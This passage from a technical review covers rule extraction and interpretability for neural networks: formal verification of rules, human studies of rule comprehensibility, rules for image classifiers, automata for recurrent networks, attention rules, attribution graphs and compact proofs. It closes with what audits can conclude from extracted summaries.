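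The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" therefore holds exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. It has one range for each input and a single conclusion, so it is about as readable as a rule can be. The difficulty of verifying it comes entirely from the network, so a short rule may be no easier to verify than a long one.

This is a worst-case result, and many rules about real networks may be easy to check. Anyone can confirm a counterexample to a rule by running the network once, but a proof that the rule holds may have to exclude a huge number of activation patterns.

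Wurm also asks when a set of rules determines a network's output completely. If the conclusions only compare outputs with fixed numbers, a finite set of rules can do this only for a network whose output never changes. For example, suppose a network outputs $x$ when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and a rule only requires the output to be between 0 and 1 for that range. Another network could follow a bent line from 0 to 1 and obey the same rule. Adding rules with narrower ranges reduces the possible differences between such networks but can't eliminate them. Exact translations avoid this problem because their conclusions are linear functions of the features. The problem also doesn't arise if the rules only have to match a yes-or-no answer, as with NN2Rules.

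### Checking rules with a modern solver

Prophecy checks its rules with Marabou, a solver that searches for an input that satisfies a set of constraints on a network. Marabou either finds such an input, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. To check a rule for the digit 5 on a network that classifies handwritten digits, Prophecy runs nine queries, one for each other digit. Each query searches for an input that satisfies the rule but makes the network score that other digit higher than the digit 5.

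Marabou proved the rule for 5 in 15 seconds. The rule's 12 conditions apply to the final layer, which has ten units, apparently one per digit. Most of them cap the scores for other digits, and one requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6. The rule is easy to prove because it nearly restates how the network chooses its answer. A rule for the digit 2 specified which units in an earlier layer were on and which were off. In a 20-minute check, Marabou ruled out six of the nine other digits and timed out on the other three.

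Prophecy's proofs also cover fewer inputs than its rules do. To check a rule, Prophecy takes the training images that satisfy it and limits each pixel and each unit in the layer to the range of values found in those images. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the check to the activations of one training image and, if that fails too, to the image itself. The last check always succeeds, but it covers only one image, and running the network on that image would show the same thing.

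## Whether people can read short rule sets

Fidelity scores and proofs concern how well a rule set matches its network. An auditor also has to understand the rules, and most papers on extraction assume that fewer rules and terms make this easier. In the TREPAN paper, Craven and Shavlik call comprehensibility "problematic to measure". They counted questions and symbols instead, and concluded that TREPAN's trees were as comprehensible as those of ordinary tree learners. Almost three decades later, the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues still defines comprehensibility by the number of rules and terms. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, also lists the explanation's file size in bytes.

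Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, quote Michael Pazzani's complaint in 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. Several groups have since run experiments with readers, and their results depend on what the readers had to do.

### Working out one answer

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow readers down. They wrote rule sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. Participants answered three kinds of question:

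- In a simulation question, they worked out which recommendation the rules give for a described alien.
- In a verification question, they checked whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules.
- In a counterfactual question, they decided whether that would change if one fact about the alien changed.

Each of the group's six experiments varied the length of the rule set, the number of new concepts or the number of repeated conditions, in either a recipe or a medical setting. A new concept is a combination of conditions that several rules use. It is either named and defined separately or written out in every rule that uses it. The group recruited 150 people online for each experiment but kept only the 52 to 70 who passed practice questions, so the results describe people who could already use such rules. The table shows how many seconds each change added to the time for a correct answer.

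| Change to the rule set | Medical setting | Recipe setting |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each rule's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Writing concepts out instead of naming them | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more repetition of each condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Going from two rules to ten, the range tested, added eight or nine seconds, while going from one new concept to five added about 24. New concepts had statistically significant effects in both settings, while repetition had no significant effect in either. Length had a significant effect in only one setting, which is the medical one in the paper's table but the recipe one in its text.

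None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases. By that definition, the experiments give no evidence that ten rules are less comprehensible than two, only that they take longer to use. Lage and colleagues suspect that this pattern arose because they told participants to put accuracy ahead of speed. Earlier experiments in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) had similar results. Readers were slower and less satisfied, but the effect on accuracy was much smaller. However, Lage and colleagues also cite a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people predicted a model's housing prices less accurately when the explanation was longer.

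The kind of question mattered more than the length of the rules. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer counterfactual questions than simulation questions, and got significantly more of them wrong. Audits often involve counterfactual questions, such as whether a bank's network would have accepted an applicant with a higher income.

### Questions about the whole tree

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) gave people decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and birds. Of 69 respondents, 52 completed the whole survey. They were mostly computer science students and researchers with doctorates in data mining.

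| Task | What respondents did | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Found the class that the tree gives an animal | 17.8 seconds | 97.6% |
| Explain | Worked out which features would have to change for the animal to get a different class | 27.3 seconds | 87.7% |
| Validate | Checked whether the tree agrees with a statement about a class | 15.9 seconds | 96.0% |
| Discover | Found an unusual feature that a few members of a class have | 25.9 seconds | 72.8% |

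Answer time depended most on the depth of the leaf that a reader needed. On the classify task, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons but had no effect on accuracy. The total number of leaves mattered less, because a reader classifying one animal can ignore the other branches. It mattered more when readers had to discover an unusual feature, which requires scanning the whole tree, but that finding comes from only eight questions about four trees.

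Tree size therefore affects these tasks differently. If a tree is balanced, doubling its leaves adds one question to each path, so a tree with eight leaves takes three questions per case and one with 1,024 leaves takes ten. But a reader who needs an overview of the larger tree has 128 times as many leaves to look at. With separate rules, a reader may have to go through the entire list even for a single case. Checking every pair of rules for conflicts takes 45 comparisons for ten rules and 4,950 for 100.

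The validate and discover tasks most resemble looking for errors in a model. Respondents were nearly always right when checking a specific statement, but they missed more than a quarter of the unusual features when they had to find these themselves. The data mining experts found 89% of the features and the students only 64%, although the students had taken at least an introductory data mining course and no tree had more than 11 leaves. An auditor may therefore overlook a problem that is plainly visible in a short tree.

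Readers' mistakes also add to those of the rules. Suppose a tree has 94.1% fidelity, as TREPAN's did on heart disease, and a reader applies it correctly 97.6% of the time. The reader's prediction can differ from the network's only if the tree disagrees with the network or the reader misapplies the tree, so the reader and the network agree on at least 91.7% of cases. On classification tasks, the tree's errors would then matter more than the reader's, but on the discover task the students' errors were far larger.

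Leaving out rules to shorten a list may mislead readers. Lage and colleagues cite a qualitative study by Kulesza and colleagues, who varied the accuracy and completeness of explanations of a recommendation system. Participants needed complete explanations to understand the system accurately.

### What the counts miss

Piltaver and colleagues also asked respondents to compare pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3, where 0 means equally comprehensible and 3 means that one is much more comprehensible. A tree with four leaves scored 1.92 against one with ten, and a tree with meaningful names for features and classes scored 1.54 against one with meaningless names. A diagram scored 2.31 against the same tree in plain text, but respondents had worked with such diagrams throughout the survey and may have favored them for that reason. Counts of rules or nodes don't measure differences in names or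 layout.

Names matter particularly for rules that keep hidden units as intermediate conclusions, as Trieu and Son's programs do. Intermediate conclusions can make a rule set much shorter, but the results of Lage and colleagues suggest that each one slows a reader by several seconds. Their participants were faster when a concept was written out in long rules than when they had to look up its definition. The group suggests that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan. But their concepts were small enough to write out, which is impractical for the parity of 20 inputs. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which people sometimes applied rules faster when they could recognize the intermediate conclusions.

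Negation also makes rules harder to read, and counting terms doesn't capture this. "Has feathers" and "does not have feathers" each count as one term, but Piltaver and colleagues found that people took longer to check negated statements and made more mistakes on them. Negation had a larger effect than depth, the number of leaves or the number of branches at each question.

Symbol counts can also understate the effort of using an m-of-n rule. TREPAN counts ten symbols for both "at least 5 of these 10" and "all of these 10". A reader can reject the conjunction at the first false condition, which takes two checks on average if each condition is true half the time, independently of the others. Under the same assumption, the m-of-n rule takes 8.3 checks on average, because the reader has to find five true conditions or six false ones, and has to keep count along the way. The m-of-n rule is still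 much easier than the 252 conjunctions it replaces. Neither Lage and colleagues nor Piltaver and colleagues included m-of-n conditions in their experiments, so their results don't show how much harder such rules are for people to use.

Overlapping rules also take more work to read than their number suggests. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) asked business students with no experience of these formats to classify a case, check a statement against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues, the results favored single-hit decision tables, in which exactly one entry applies to each case. In ECLAIRE, several rules can apply to the same case and vote on the outcome, so a reader has to check all 48 of its rules for estrogen receptors,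 whereas a balanced tree with 48 leaves would take five or six questions.

### Convincing rules

Fürnkranz and colleagues distinguish understanding a rule from finding it plausible, that is, accepting it as an explanation. The rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones is easy to understand but implausible.

"On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models" reports nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people on the plausibility of rules that a program had learned in four domains. People didn't prefer shorter rules in any domain, and in two they preferred longer ones. The paper relates this to the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to judge a detailed description more probable than a general one that includes it. The experiment measured only what people find convincing, so it doesn't contradict the finding that longer rule sets take more time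 to use.

This result matters for auditors because a long rule may persuade a reader with familiar-sounding details, even if some of them make no difference to the network. Lage and colleagues cite a similar problem in medicine, where Bussone and colleagues found that overly detailed explanations from decision support systems increased trust but also led people to rely too much on the systems.

Rules that conflict with what experts know pose the opposite risk. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Pazzani and colleagues changed a rule learner to ignore conditions that usually point to a different answer, because experts found the resulting rules more acceptable. This may be reasonable for a model that people will use directly, but in an extraction program it could remove the rules an auditor needs to see. For example, the rule about fungal nail infections that Bastani and colleagues extracted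 from their diabetes model looked wrong but described the model correctly.

### Whether there is a size limit

People sometimes base a limit on the size of rule sets on George Miller's 1956 argument that working memory holds about seven items. As Lage and colleagues point out, an item can be a complex unit. The nine letters CIAFBINSA, for example, are easy to remember as three abbreviations. The number of items in a rule set therefore depends on what the reader already knows. Readers who have the rules on a page also don't have to memorize them all.

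The experiments don't show how large a rule set can get before people struggle to read it, because they tested only small ones. Lage and colleagues stopped at 10 rules, and Piltaver and colleagues at decision trees with 11 leaves. Across 11 of these small trees, the average difficulty rating correlated more strongly with the number of leaves (0.97) than with tree depth (0.57). But no tree had an average rating as high as "difficult to comprehend", and Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to large trees.

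Most extracted rule sets are well outside this range. TREPAN's limit of 15 questions allows 16 leaves, but each question can contain many conditions. ECLAIRE's shortest rule sets averaged 30 rules, and the sets that Shams and colleagues call comprehensible had medians of 103 and 137 rules. A cut-off of 50 rules would be five times as long as the longest list in the experiments of Lage and colleagues.

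If each additional rule kept adding about one second, answering a question about a single case would take 40 to 47 seconds longer with 50 rules than with ten. With the 1,485 rules that ECLAIRE extracted on MiniBooNE, it would take about 25 to 29 minutes longer. Fifty rules might therefore be manageable for looking up one answer. There is much less reason to think a reader would understand all 50 as a whole, because the students missed many unusual features in trees with at most 11 leaves.

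## Symbolic summaries of image classifiers and language models

The readers in those experiments worked with conditions they could recognize, such as whether an animal has feathers. An image classifier instead receives the brightness of each pixel, and a language model receives tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A condition on one pixel means little to a reader, and what it tests depends on where the object sits in the image. If a handwritten 7 moves two pixels to the right, the image still shows a 7, but the condition "pixel 412 is bright" now tests a different part of it. Text has the same problem, with far more possible conditions. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Rules for passages of 64 tokens could use about 3.2 million conditions such as "token 17 is 'if'", and one extra word at the start of a passage would shift every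 token after it to a new position.

Later methods use rules about larger units, such as patches of an image, detectors inside the network, or a state that sums up the text so far. These units can make rules much shorter, as the parity example showed, but the reader then has to know what each unit means.

### Image patches

Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, write rules about squares of 7 by 7 pixels. For the MNIST digits, their method works like this:

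1. A small network learns to guess which digit an image shows from one patch and its position.
2. The program applies this network to every patch. A 28-by-28 image has 22 × 22 = 484 overlapping patches, and each gets a probability for each of the ten digits, which makes 4,840 numbers.
3. A larger network learns to classify the image from these probabilities and the 784 original pixels. The rules describe this larger network.
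4. The larger network's first layer rounds every input to one of a limited number of levels. The borders between levels serve as the cut-offs in the rules.
5. For each training image, the program builds a rule one condition at a time, always adding the condition that raises fidelity most.
6. It ranks the rules by how many training images they cover and keeps them in that order until every training image has a rule.

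One rule for the digit 0 covers 3,362 training images. It requires three patches that look like parts of a 0 and one dark pixel. A rule for 9 requires three patches that look like parts of a 9 and a fourth, near the bottom, that doesn't look like part of an 8, because an 8 could satisfy the other three conditions.

The group also tested the method on CIFAR-10, which contains small color photographs of animals and vehicles, and on FER2013, which contains faces that the network sorts into happy and not happy. The last row of the table follows from the two above it.

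| | MNIST | FER2013 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's accuracy | 99.6% | 92.5% | 92.7% |
| Rules | 1,825 | 7,277 | 22,233 |
| Conditions per rule | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Training images covered by the average rule | 473 | 23 | 6 |
| Fidelity on test images | 99.1% | 91.5% | 76.6% |
| Test images that match no rule | 2.1% | 16.0% | 24.4% |
| Fidelity where at least one rule applies | 99.0% | 89.9% | 69.0% |

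When an image matches no rule, Boutay and colleagues' rule set uses the network's own answer, and they count this as agreement. Doing so raises the fidelity score on CIFAR-10 by more than seven points. When a rule does apply, the rule set and the network disagree on almost a third of the images.

The rules are short, but the CIFAR-10 set has one for every 2.2 training images and about 88,000 conditions in total. Boutay and colleagues attribute this to the variety of the photographs, since a cat can appear in any position, size or orientation, whereas digits and faces are usually centered. The method also accounts for some of the set's size because it requires every rule to match the network perfectly on the training images.

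The conditions are also harder to interpret than they look. On CIFAR-10, the network that classifies single patches is only 33% accurate, so a condition such as "this patch looks like a frog" often has nothing to do with frogs. One rule for trucks, which covers seven training images, requires the network to assign some probability of "frog" to a patch on the front of the truck, apparently because of its brown and gray colors. It also requires some probability of "ship" for the patch where the truck's body meets the wheels.

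### Detectors inside the network

A program can use the units that a classifier already has, with no need to train a separate network to supply them. Convolutional networks, the standard design for image classification in the 2010s, contain kernels that each respond to one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in the image. A kernel's output therefore doesn't depend on exact position the way a pixel's value does.

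Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extract rules about a network's kernels. Their program adds up each kernel's activity over the whole image and counts the kernel as on if the total is above its average for the training images. A decision tree then predicts the network's answer from these on-or-off values. They tested the program on a network with 13 convolutional layers and 512 kernels in the last one. Each of the ten tasks was to tell apart three kinds of road scene, chosen from five.

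For the last layer, the programs had 25 to 36 rules and 127 to 197 conditions. On test images they were 0.1 to 21.3 percentage points less accurate than the network. The most accurate program separated desert roads, forest roads and streets with 25 rules and classified 90.3% of the images correctly, against 94.7% for the network. This program and the network must therefore agree on between 85.0% and 95.6% of the images.

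These rule sets are among the shortest for any network of this size, but at first their conditions are only kernel numbers. Townsend and colleagues labeled each kernel by hand after looking at the ten images that activate it most strongly. Some kernels were easy to label, and one rule became "if there is a crowd and no grass, it is a street". They called another kernel "grey" because some of its images had large gray areas. They found no clear common feature in the images for a third and labeled it "TreesMisc". They suggest that such a kernel may respond to a regularity that people have no word for.

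The labels are also less exact than the rules. "Crowd" describes ten images, but the condition is true for every image on which the kernel is more active than average, and many of those may not show a crowd. The labeled rules can still make a mistake understandable. The network classified one tree-lined street as a forest, and so did a rule that requires trees and no walls, crowds or animals. In that image, the trees hid the walls of the houses.

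When Townsend and colleagues extended the rules to more layers, the programs grew exponentially and became less accurate, as DeepRED's did. The team hoped to automate the labeling. According to Boutay and colleagues, Padalkar and colleagues have since done so with a method that allows several concepts per kernel, but people first have to mark the objects in the images.

### Automata for sequences

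Rules for language must work for inputs of any length. A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, after each one. An automaton also updates its state after each symbol, but it has only a fixed number of possible states. Each of its transitions is a rule such as "in state 3, after reading b, go to state 5", and the final state determines the answer. Parity, which takes so many conjunctive rules, needs an automaton with only two states and four transitions, whatever the length of the sequence.

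Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use a learning procedure called L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. Like TREPAN, it learns by submitting inputs to the network:

1. The program gives the network many short sequences. It assigns two sequences to the same state if the network gives the same answers whatever continuation the program adds to them.
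2. From these groups it builds the smallest automaton that fits all the answers.
3. It builds a cruder automaton by dividing the network's possible states into a few regions, and compares the two.
4. When they disagree on a sequence, it runs the network on that sequence. If the network contradicts the automaton from step 2, the program returns to step 1 with the counterexample. If the network contradicts the cruder one, the program splits one of the regions.
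5. It stops when the two automata agree or time runs out.

Every state in the resulting automaton exists because the network treated some actual sequences differently. A large automaton therefore reflects complicated behavior in the network rather than a wasteful method. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network on every sequence.

The method worked well on simple problems. Weiss and colleagues trained nine networks on random patterns that an automaton with ten states can describe. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. All nine agreed with their networks on at least 99.8% of the test sequences, including sequences of 1,000 symbols. An older method, which divides each number in the network's state into equal intervals, often produced automata with more than 60,000 states from the same networks.

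Balanced parentheses are harder, because no finite automaton can track nesting of unlimited depth. Each counterexample added one more level of nesting to the automaton, up to eight levels, and the automaton then agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training sequences. The next-to-last counterexample was an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,600 training examples correctly. When Weiss and colleagues searched for counterexamples by random sampling instead, the automata for two such networks handled only two and three levels and had 87% and 94% fidelity.

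Another network learned to recognize simple email addresses and classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the program found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The test examples came from the same generator as the training examples, so they did not reveal this error. Although the search exposed the error, it didn't produce a usable summary. After about three minutes, the program proposed an automaton with 134 states and 5,092 transitions for an alphabet of 38 characters, and the automaton's answers on the training examples were close to random.

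### Rules for attention in a language model

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and feedforward layers, which process each position separately. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each of which can use information from any earlier token. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) argue that finite automata can't capture everything such a layer can compute, so they use a different kind of rule.

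Friedman and colleagues write rules in terms of features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activations as a sum of a few items from a long list. Each item is a feature, and it is active only for some passages. Researchers usually guess what a feature means by reading the passages that activate it most. Friedman and colleagues instead try to state when the feature becomes active. Their program starts from autoencoders for the input and output of an attention head and produces a list of rules for each output feature.

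For the token at position $t$, a head combines the tokens up to that point:

$$y_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i , \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j \le t} e^{s_{t,j}}} .$$

Here $v_i$ measures how strongly token $i$ promotes the output feature, or suppresses it if $v_i$ is negative. The score $s_{t,i}$ comes from the features of the two tokens, and $a_{t,i}$ is the resulting share of attention. The output feature is active when $y_t$ is positive.

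Three kinds of rule follow from this one sum. Suppose that an output feature promotes the word "English" after "speaks". "Toronto" has an attention score of 2 and a value of 1, "Montreal" has a score of 3 and a value of −1, and all other tokens have 0 for both. In passages of ten tokens, the sum comes out as follows:

- With one "Toronto", it is 7.39/16.39 = 0.45, so the feature is active. The rule is "Toronto ... speaks → English", which Friedman and colleagues call a skip-gram rule.
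- With one "Toronto" and one "Montreal", it is (7.39 − 20.09)/35.48 = −0.36, and the feature is off. "Montreal" takes most of the attention and cancels the skip-gram rule, so the passage follows an absence rule.
- With three "Toronto"s and one "Montreal", it is (22.17 − 20.09)/48.25 = 0.04, and the feature is active again. The result depends on which city appears often enough, which makes this a counting rule.

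Friedman and colleagues applied their method to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads. For each output feature, they took the 100 input features that promote it most and, for each of those, the 100 current-token features that direct the most attention to it. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs either by the size of their scores or by each pair's effect on the output feature on a small set of training passages.

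The fidelity test was whether the highest-ranked skip-gram rules predict that a feature is active. The test passages for each feature came from the 100 that activated it most and 100 that didn't activate it at all. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules and still had lower scores.

These scores probably overstate the rules' accuracy, because the test leaves out every passage that activates a feature weakly. It also uses equal numbers of active and inactive cases, although most features are off almost all the time. Suppose a rule set detects 90% of the active cases and wrongly flags 5% of the inactive ones. In the balanced test, about 95% of its positive predictions are right. If the feature is active for one token in a thousand of ordinary text, that share falls below 2%.

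Friedman and colleagues also found many features that another input could switch off, as "Montreal" does in the example. They give the share as over a fourth of features in their abstract, over a third in their introduction and a majority in their results section. One such feature is active at the end of web addresses unless the word "twitter" appears earlier. Reading the passages that activate a feature wouldn't reveal such a rule, because the interfering word is usually missing from them. When the researchers added interfering words to passages in which a first-layer feature was active, its activity fell.

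Only the rules for the first layer translate directly into words, because each input there corresponds to one token. In later layers, the rules' conditions are learned features. Describing the whole model would also take many rules. Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head, and describing only those with 100 rules each would take about 1.4 million in total.

### Replacement models and attribution graphs

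Friedman and colleagues try to cover every passage in which one feature is active, whereas research at Anthropic describes many features at once for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) builds a replacement model that substitutes a more readable component, a cross-layer transcoder, for the feedforward layers. The transcoder learns to imitate those layers' output using sparse features. Because it is a surrogate for part of the model, a natural measure of its fidelity is how often the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original.

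The program then draws an attribution graph for a chosen prompt. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, which describes an open-source version, the graph shows the direct effect of each input token, active feature and error node on the other features and on the scores of possible next tokens. Error nodes represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so the graph's total matches the model on that prompt however poor the transcoder is. For example, if a next token's score of 10 comes 6 from features, 1 directly from the input tokens and 3 from error nodes, the graph accounts for the whole score, but 30% of it is unexplained.

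Attribution graphs resemble the exact rule for a single decision in a ReLU network, which holds the pattern of active units fixed. The first attribution graphs similarly held the model's attention pattern on the prompt fixed, so they couldn't explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added explanations of the attention pattern itself. But an attribution graph, unlike the exact rule, doesn't specify which other inputs it covers.

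Researchers can test the graphs by setting a feature to a different value, running the model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This tests the causes of one answer rather than agreement over many inputs. Researchers have also applied the method to larger models than those in the other work in this section. Willison reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that Anthropic applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and found that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, has since published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind.

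### Simplified models on new kinds of data

A summary of a language model is usually based on a simplified version of its activations, which may match the model only on familiar data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training small transformers on sequences of 20 kinds of brackets, nested up to ten levels deep, and measuring how well they predicted closing brackets. The transformers were almost perfect on new arrangements of brackets and about 75% accurate on sequences with deeper nesting.

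The researchers then simplified the second attention layer in three ways. One version kept only a few directions of variation in the vectors that determine attention. Another replaced each vector with the center of the nearest cluster, much as earlier programs did to turn recurrent networks into automata. The third gave all the attention to the token with the highest score.

With only four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original on almost 100% of sequences whose bracket arrangements had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the two agreed considerably less often, although the original still predicted almost perfectly. Someone relying on the simplified model would have concluded that the original generalizes worse than it does. The version that attends to one token matched the original on new arrangements but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting,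 so it would have made the original look better than it is.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified vectors keep only coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even. That is enough for easy sequences, but it doesn't distinguish depth 4 from depth 6.

They found a similar gap in larger transformers that predict the next character of computer code. The models learned from Java functions, and simplifying their attention heads changed more predictions on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when a model had to repeat a name from earlier in the function. Simplifying one head reduced agreement with the original model on such names to 75% in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. These comparisons include only characters that the original model predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the simplified models reproduce its mistakes.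 Deeper nesting produced no noticeable gap in Java code, unlike in the bracket sequences.

The same caution applies to the attention rules from 2025. Their test passages came from the text used to train the autoencoders, so the scores don't show whether the rules would hold for another language or for computer code.

### Proofs from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, asked how much they could prove about a model's performance from an explanation of how it works. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one single-head attention layer and no feedforward layer. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs.

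The explanation is short. The head pays more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. If the other three numbers are each 5 below the largest, the largest gets 99% of the attention. If they are each only 1 below, it gets 53%, so the model has more difficulty when the numbers are close.

Gross and colleagues then wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which computes a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a model over all inputs. The brute-force strategy runs the model on every input, while the others use parts of the explanation to avoid checking each input separately. Because attention averages over tokens, one of these can show that a model answers 50 for the sequence 10, 50, 30, 20 by checking only simpler sequences, such as 10, 50, 10, 20 and 30, 50, 30, 20, which contain at most three different numbers.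 The proof assumes that anything it can't account for is as harmful as possible.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group small numbers together and limit the parts of the model separately | 2 million | 70.2% |
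| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using a little of the explanation makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another 16 times shorter lowers the guarantee by 25 points or more. Some of the other short proofs guarantee less than 0.001%.

The short proofs give such loose bounds because small errors can compound. If each of four factors may be off by 10%, their product may be off by up to 46%. In a real model the errors mostly don't compound this way, but a proof must allow for the worst case unless it includes a reason why they don't. When Gross and colleagues separately approximated the four matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one. They suspect that often no short explanation exists for why errors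 don't accumulate across layers, which would be a serious obstacle for larger models.

They also found that a better explanation gives a better proof of the same length. Many of the short proofs assume that the attention a number receives depends only on its size. These proofs could guarantee higher accuracy for models that came closer to meeting this assumption.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations from any source, and cites Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025) for further work with the method. This grade combines fidelity and length in a way that the older measures don't. A rule set with high fidelity on a sample can still be useless for a proof if the cases it misses might be harmful.

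### What carries over from rule extraction

As in the 1990s, descriptions become longer or less accurate as they cover more layers. The newer summaries differ from the older ones in how much of the model they describe. A TREPAN tree gives an answer for every input, so its fidelity can be compared with that of any other rule set for the same network. A list of attention rules predicts only whether one feature in one head is active, and Friedman and colleagues leave it to future work to combine such lists into a description of the whole model. An attribution graph explains one answer to one prompt. Neither gives a fidelity figure for the whole model that can be compared with TREPAN's.

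The names of the symbols are another source of error. KBANN's hidden units had names before training, but a language model's features get theirs afterwards, based on a selection of passages, so each name is itself a surrogate with its own fidelity. Suppose a rule has two conditions, and a reader relying on the features' names judges each condition correctly 90% of the time, independently of the other. The reader will then judge both correctly only 81% of the time, even if the rule matches the model perfectly.

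Friedman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues as evidence that such descriptions are often incomplete or inaccurate. They also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues, who found earlier that example passages can suggest a misleading meaning if they come from too narrow a collection of text. Interventions can catch some wrong labels. If a researcher switches on a feature labeled "Canadian cities" and the model begins to write about Australia, the label is wrong. Even if the model writes about Canada, the feature may also respond to inputs the researcher never tried.

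## What an audit can conclude from an extracted summary

An auditor usually wants to report either that a model does something or that it never does it. An extracted summary helps much more with the first kind of claim.

### Claims that a model does something

One input is enough to show that a model can behave in a certain way, and an auditor can use an extracted rule to choose that input. Suppose a rule extracted from a bank's network predicts default whenever an applicant's debt is above 10 (in thousands). The auditor finds an application with a debt of 12 for which the network predicts default, changes the debt to 8 and submits it again. If the network now predicts repayment, its prediction for this applicant depends on debt. This conclusion rests on two of the network's own predictions, so it would hold even if the rule set had a fidelity of only 60%. However, it applies only to this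 applicant and doesn't establish that the network predicts default for everyone with a debt above 10, which would mean that it never predicts repayment for such a person.

Bastani and colleagues also looked for the pattern in the nail infection rule in the diabetes model itself. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes a case in which she thinks a summary led to the wrong conclusion. COMPAS is a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of the same. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and race is correlated with age and criminal history. A linear model may therefore give race some weight to compensate for nonlinear patterns it can't reproduce. Rudin considers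 it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations.

### Claims that a model never does something

A rule set with 95% fidelity can entirely miss one of the network's behaviors. Suppose no rule mentions an applicant's employer, but the network predicts default for everyone who works for one particular company. These applicants make up 0.1% of the total, and the rules predict repayment for all of them. In a million applications, the network and the rules would disagree on 50,000, including all 1,000 from that company.

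More generally, if a behavior occurs on a share $q$ of inputs and the rules disagree with the network on a share $d$, the rules must reproduce the behavior on at least a share $q - d$ of inputs. This lower bound is above zero only when fidelity exceeds $1 - q$, which is 99.9% in the example. Even the shorter NN2Rules list for Adult Income, with 99.2% fidelity, disagrees with the network on 0.8% of inputs, eight times the share on which the behavior occurs.

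Size limits make an extracted summary likely to omit rare behavior. TREPAN's score for a leaf can't be higher than the share of inputs that reach it. A leaf that only these applicants reach would score at most 0.001, compared with 0.04 and 0.05 for the leaves in the earlier example, so the program would probably reach its limit on questions before splitting that leaf.

Testing the network directly is simpler than using an extracted summary if the auditor knows which behavior to look for. If the behavior never occurs in 3,000 random inputs, the $3/n$ bound gives 95% confidence that it occurs on fewer than 0.1% of inputs. Establishing 99.9% fidelity with the same confidence would take as many tests, with no mismatches between the summary and the network.

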